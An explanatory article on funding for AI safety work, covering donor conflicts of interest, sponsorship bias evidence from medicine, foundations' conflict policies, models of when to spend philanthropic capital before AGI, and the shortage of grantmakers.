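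Defenders of these donors reply that they understand the risks better than most philanthropists, and that someone who has given a fortune away can't be protecting it. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic's staff spent their money on improving their own industry. They know that industry well but may know little about malaria or American schools.

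The founders' figures support only part of this defence. At the listing price, each pledge averages $16 billion, and the founder keeps another $4 billion. A law that halved Anthropic's value would cost the average founder $2 billion personally and reduce their future gifts by $8 billion. Having $2 billion instead of $4 billion would hardly change a founder's life, so greed is probably the smaller problem. But a founder who planned to save lives with the $8 billion could sincerely believe the law would lead to more deaths, and oppose it for that reason.

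Fore reports that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The question might deter people who care only about money, but candidates can prepare an answer, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

Bias can come from beliefs as well as money. Employees who believe that Anthropic makes the world safer will prefer grants that help it succeed, even if they own no shares. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. His critics call this motivated reasoning, but he might hold the same view even if he had never worked for an AI company.

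Some donors have acted against their financial interests. Jaan Tallinn invested early in Anthropic and still pays for work on restricting AI. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four such politicians. These donations are evidence that people and companies with a financial stake in AI sometimes support regulation, although a careful company can gain from rules that mainly burden its less careful rivals.

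Tallinn became rich through Skype before he invested in AI, so he may be a poor guide to what thousands of newly wealthy employees will do. Their own donations will be more informative once they are free to give. If they fund alignment research but almost nothing that could slow Anthropic down, the critics will have been largely right.

### Sponsorship in medicine and universities

Medicine has much better evidence on whether sponsors influence research. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were about 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results, and about 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-funded studies would.

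Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. The sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on most measures, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. The bias may arise when a company compares its drug with a weak alternative or leaves disappointing results unpublished. Companies may also run more trials of products they already expect to work, which would explain some of the difference without anyone distorting the research.

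The comparison with drug manufacturers is closest when an AI company pays for tests of its own model, because it too can choose a test that favors its model and keep quiet about a bad result. Checking the testers' calculations would miss both problems. It would help more if the testers published their plans beforehand and reported every result.

A gift from an Anthropic employee to an alignment research group differs from drug trial sponsorship because the employee usually doesn't design the experiments and no product depends on one paper. The gift therefore probably distorts individual results less. Donors may have more influence over which questions researchers study. The medical figures are little help in judging that influence, because they compare only studies that somebody chose to run.

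University AI research also depends heavily on the industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to influence science. They examined computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

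That finding shows how common the ties are, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions. Tenured professors also keep their salaries if they lose a company's grant. Staff at a non-profit that gets 80% of its money from one donor don't have that protection, so they could face more pressure even if the donor has no stake in AI.

### What conflict rules can prevent

Coefficient gives its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, to keep its AI policy work independent. It announced this rule in October 2026. The shares won't produce cash for some time, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

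The rule leaves Coefficient with a weak indirect interest in the value of the shares. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it would provide $212 million of a $276 million grant to the same charity. If the shares later brought the charity $100 million, Coefficient could cut its own support by up to that amount and spend the savings on something else. It would not have to, because the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years. The separation would have been more complete if the shares had gone to a charity that Coefficient had never supported.

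The rule also doesn't cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and that it was worth about $500 million that November. They moved it partly to dispel any perception of a conflict. They own no shares in OpenAI. They won't profit personally if Anthropic does well, but they will have more to give away, which is a smaller version of the founders' problem.

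Coefficient Giving has separate rules for its employees, who can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list or trade on confidential information that could move a price. The policy covers individual shares and bets on prediction markets, but exempts index funds. Coefficient also encourages staff to observe a recipient's board meetings rather than join the board. Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board.

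Astralis Foundation avoids the conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties that are active in AI policy. METR, which tests models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy in March 2026 on gifts from these companies' employees.

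Refusing AI money can make an organisation more dependent on a few donors. If it turns down donations from Anthropic's staff, it gives up what may become the largest new source of support, and will probably rely more on Coefficient. That may be worth it for a group such as METR, whose findings are useful only if people trust them. A training course has less reason to refuse, since its teachers don't judge whether Anthropic's models are safe.

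Pooled funds can ease both problems, but only if no donor supplies too much of the money. If 12 donors contribute equally, the fund loses about 8% of its money when one leaves, and recipients needn't worry much about offending any one of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, would lose nearly half of its main 2026 round if Moskovitz withdrew. Astralis says that none of its donors dominates, though a single team chooses the grants.

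A recipient's freedom also depends on how long its money lasts. Epoch's renewal from Coefficient runs for three years, so Epoch could publish something unwelcome to Coefficient in the first year and still have two years to find another funder. A group on a one-year grant might have to ask for renewal within months.

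## Whether to spend now or later

Every funder has to decide how much of its capital to spend this year. If it waits, it earns a return on the money and may learn how to use it better. But training people and building organisations takes time, and money held back might not be spent until after AGI has been developed.

Suppose a donor earns 8% a year on investments, and any money left when AGI arrives is useless. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in the coming year, waiting a year turns $100 into $102.60 of useful money on average, so waiting is slightly better. If the chance is 10%, waiting leaves only $97.20. The donor breaks even at about 7.4%. This assumes that a dollar buys as much safety next year as it does today, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

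### Patient philanthropy

Money invested for long periods can grow enormously. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing to $17 million over 200 years at 5% a year. Trammell, an economist, studied when a donor should wait that long.

For a funder acting alone, a standard result in economics gives the share of capital to spend each year:

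*r* − (*r* − *d*)/*η*

Here *r* is the yearly return, and *d* is the discount rate, or how much less the funder values a benefit for each year of delay. *η* measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks as spending grows. If *η* is 1, each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, and the formula reduces to *d*. A funder that discounts by 1% a year then spends 1% of its capital a year, whatever return it earns.

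Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, points out that a funder must also consider how its spending affects what other funders do. Suppose a patient funder has $10 million and discounts by 1% a year, while others in the same field have $90 million and discount by 10%. The patient funder would like the whole group to spend $1 million a year, but the others already spend $9 million, so it should spend nothing and invest. If everyone earns 5% and the others keep spending 10% of their capital a year, their spending will take about 44 years to fall below 1% of the combined capital. The others may spend even faster if they expect the patient funder to take over. The main exception to waiting is a brief opportunity to do an unusual amount of good.

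The possible arrival of AGI undermines this argument, because even a funder who cares equally about every generation must allow for the chance that AGI arrives before the money has its effect. If that chance is 10% a year, the funder's discount rate rises above 10%, which leaves little reason to save. Patient donors have reason to save mainly if they expect AGI to take decades, or think their money will still do good after it arrives.

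Irlam (2017), in *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, gives a different reason for funders to wait, which is that they may still be gaining knowledge. But funders learn partly from the results of their grants, so if they all waited, they would learn slowly. Irlam also found that timing mattered only moderately. Depending on the cause, the best strategy did 19% to 29% better than spending at a constant rate.

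### A model of spending on AGI safety

The most detailed attempt to include AGI comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. With their main guesses filled in, the model works as follows:

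1. Money grows with returns and shrinks with spending. Its yearly change is *rM* − *x* − *y*, where *M* is the funder's capital, *x* is spending on research and *y* is spending on influence.
2. Research, *R*, changes by *x*⁰·³ − 0.03*R*. Doubling the research budget therefore produces only 1.23 times as much new research each year, and about 3% of the existing stock becomes obsolete.
3. Influence, *I*, changes by *c* × *y*⁰·² × *I*⁰·³ − 0.25*I*. It fades quickly, losing half its value in 2.8 years. The factor *c* falls as more people compete for developers' attention. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.
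4. Research and influence combine into a single number for preparedness, *S*. Having more of one makes up only partly for a shortage of the other.
5. The chance that AGI goes well is 1/(1 + exp(−*l*(*S* − *k*))), an S-shaped curve. Here *k* is the preparedness needed for an even chance, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparedness helps most in the middle and little at either end.
6. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well. It reduces the result by 2% for each year of delay, mainly to allow for other catastrophes, and adds up the years.

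A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The problem counts as easy if AGI would have had a 25% chance of going well had it arrived in 2022, medium if the chance was 10%, and hard if it was 4%.

| Difficulty | Median date for AGI: 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
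| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

A later arrival of AGI always favours slower spending, but the effect of a harder problem depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is far off, a funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat lower part of the S-shaped curve, where a little spending achieves almost nothing, so it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save, and a harder problem calls for more spending immediately.

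Timing also matters much more when AGI is close. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best spending schedule improves the total score by 39% in the medium case with a median AGI date of 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a median date of 2050.

The inputs are rough. Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more" when choosing them. When he later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Both are above the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending in 2022, but far below the highest figures in the table.

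A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% yearly discount was much too high for risks other than AGI. At that rate, success in 2100 is worth only 21% as much as success in 2022, and a lower discount would favour saving. The model also starts with capital growing by 20% a year, largely because new donors had been joining the field. A funder that spends its own money gives up the investment return but doesn't usually drive away new donors, so the model overstates the loss from spending and makes saving look better than it is.

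The estimate of the field's wealth also included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half the total. That $17 billion disappeared the month after Cook and Corlouer published.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come soon. Saving is less risky in that model because money left over after AGI can still do good, whereas Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. A donor who expects philanthropy to matter after AGI should therefore spend more slowly than their table suggests.

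When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the AGI date in the 2030 column was eight years away. A funder who still expects AGI around 2030 now has about half that time. Under the model, faster spending is probably better with less time left, but calculating how much faster requires new estimates of the field's money, research and influence.

### The case for haste in 2026

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving argued for spending quickly. It had committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using the technology. The head remains uncertain, however, and thinks most of Coefficient's work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took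 much longer.

Coefficient's multi-year commitments give recipients time to plan, but they leave it less freedom to respond to what it learns.

Funders who spend now can support slow projects as well as quick ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AGI is close, while building up AI safety research in China is worth more if AGI is further away. Slow work like this may have to start now to be ready in time. Urgent projects can also train people who will be useful if AGI takes longer than expected.

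Funders have reasons to save some of their money. If AI systems learn to do good safety research, a dollar spent on computing could buy far more of it in a few years than it can now. Funders may also want money available in case they get a clear warning shortly before AGI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a six-month warning during which funders could spend a tenth of their money improved the total score by 36%. But the warning also made it best to spend faster beforehand, because funders who already had research and influence could do more in those six months.

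### The expected wave of donations

Coefficient's other reason for acting quickly is that many new donors may soon arrive. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. The estimate comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Its lower figure assumes that donors will have $370 billion in assets and give away 10% of it each year. According to The Next Web, about $220 billion of that is the foundation's stake in OpenAI, and the rest would come from Anthropic's founders and employees. At the same rate, giving $100 billion a year would require $1 trillion in assets.

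The 10% is the weakest assumption. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that even rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns urging them to give more. At those rates, $370 billion would yield about $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Those rates may be too low for this money, since the OpenAI Foundation's shares already belong to a charity and Anthropic's founders have pledged most of theirs. The contributor thinks Ransohoff's figure could be far too low or far too high.

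Early giving is much closer to the lower rate. The foundation's promise of $1 billion, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026), is less than 0.5% of $220 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Employees who put shares into donor-advised funds can claim the tax deduction immediately, so they have no tax reason to hurry the grants.

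Only part of the money will go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* arrives at $6.84 billion a year after allowing for donors who give slowly, prefer other causes or can't yet sell their shares. It calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, but the figure is almost four times what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

If that much money is coming, a dollar given before it arrives may do more good than one given afterwards. Suppose AI safety receives $2 billion this year and $8 billion the year after next. A donor's $20 million would increase the field's funding by 1% if given this year, but by only 0.25% if given two years later. If each 1% increase does about as much good in either year, the donor should wait only if the $20 million would grow to at least $80 million in those two years.

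Trammell argues that a patient funder should wait because other funders spend too early. In AI safety, the largest donors may arrive late, so the same reasoning favours spending before they do.

Spending now can also prepare the field to use more money later. Coefficient Giving argues that funding received today is worth more than funding received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. A group of ten people that doubles its staff every year will have 40 when the additional money arrives in two years, but only 20 if it starts growing a year late.

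Organisations may grow in expectation of money that never comes, as happened to groups that relied on FTX. Early funding is safer when it pays for something that would still be useful without later funding, such as a researcher's training or a public dataset. The argument for spending now is also weaker for work the new donors are unlikely to support. Someone who wants to fund campaigns against building AGI can't assume that Anthropic's employees will fund them later, and may want to save enough to keep the campaigns going.

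### The exchange over unspent money

New donations won't help if nobody has time to decide where they should go. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient urged people to apply for grantmaking jobs there. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million. Without that hire, he said, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

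Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he believed could make good use of an extra $10 million, though he didn't claim to have thought it through. They were Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander was puzzled about why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works. If it doesn't work, he thought, the fund was doing harm and should stop.

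Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might still lack money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more money. Coefficient funded it not long ago and can't reinvestigate every recipient every few months.
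- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to do so soon.

More grantmakers would help with the last two. They would do little for an organisation that is trying to depend less on Coefficient, or one that Coefficient has judged to be below its bar. A funding gap is therefore poor evidence of a staff shortage unless the reason for the gap is known. Muehlhauser added that Alexander might sometimes not have heard that an organisation had just received a large grant.

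His answer also explains why Coefficient doesn't copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His team expected its new staff to spend much of their time working out what the field lacked, designing an organisation to provide it and recruiting a founder. This takes far longer per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient had closed one of its calls for proposals to make time for this work, although he would have preferred to do both. The shortage therefore results partly from the kind of grantmaking Coefficient has chosen. That choice may be right if nobody has applied to fill the field's most serious gaps.

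Muehlhauser also had specific information that made him doubt some of the fund's recipients, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same decisions. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. This would take much less time than investigating the applicants again and help evaluators distinguish a neglected project from one that Coefficient had considered and rejected.

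Coefficient may also be looking for a narrow range of candidates. Alexander had heard from Julian Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that some of his best hires had come almost straight from university. But he said he could take on only as many beginners as his senior staff could manage, so hiring will relieve the shortage slowly.

80,000 Hours thinks the field will need dozens more grantmakers even if giving only doubles from its 2026 level. Based on Muehlhauser's figures, directing another $1.85 billion a year would take about 19 to 62 people.

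### What faster decisions cost

A funder that can't hire enough grantmakers can ask each one to investigate less. Hazell reported that when Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in size, its grants more than tripled, and the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team hadn't been running out of good projects. But Coefficient was judging its own recent work, and the growth came from adding staff, so this is weak evidence about what happens when each grantmaker investigates less.

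Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 20 grants a year thoroughly or 50 quickly, all of the same size. Of these grants, 10% are harmful if the investigation is thorough and 16% if it is quick. Each good grant is worth 1 unit.

| Damage done by a harmful grant | Total from 20 thorough investigations | Total from 50 quick ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 16 | 34 |
| 4 units | 10 | 10 |
| 6 units | 6 | −6 |

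Speed is better here as long as a harmful grant does less than four times as much harm as a good grant does good. The table slightly favours speed because it leaves out the value of the money the slower grantmaker still has at the end of the year.

Grantmakers have told 80,000 Hours about grants they regret. Some were based on poor judgement or faulty research and mostly wasted money. Others did harm, for example by funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash or weak research that discredited a promising approach. A quick decision makes more sense when a failed project would probably have no effect. A new lobbying campaign could turn politicians against the whole field, so it may be worth taking a few more weeks to ask questions.

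Funders can also save staff time by making each grant larger, since checking a $20 million proposal needn't take 20 times as long as checking a $1 million one. This favours organisations that funders already know. It also makes mistakes more expensive, since missing the same problem could waste $20 million instead of $1 million.
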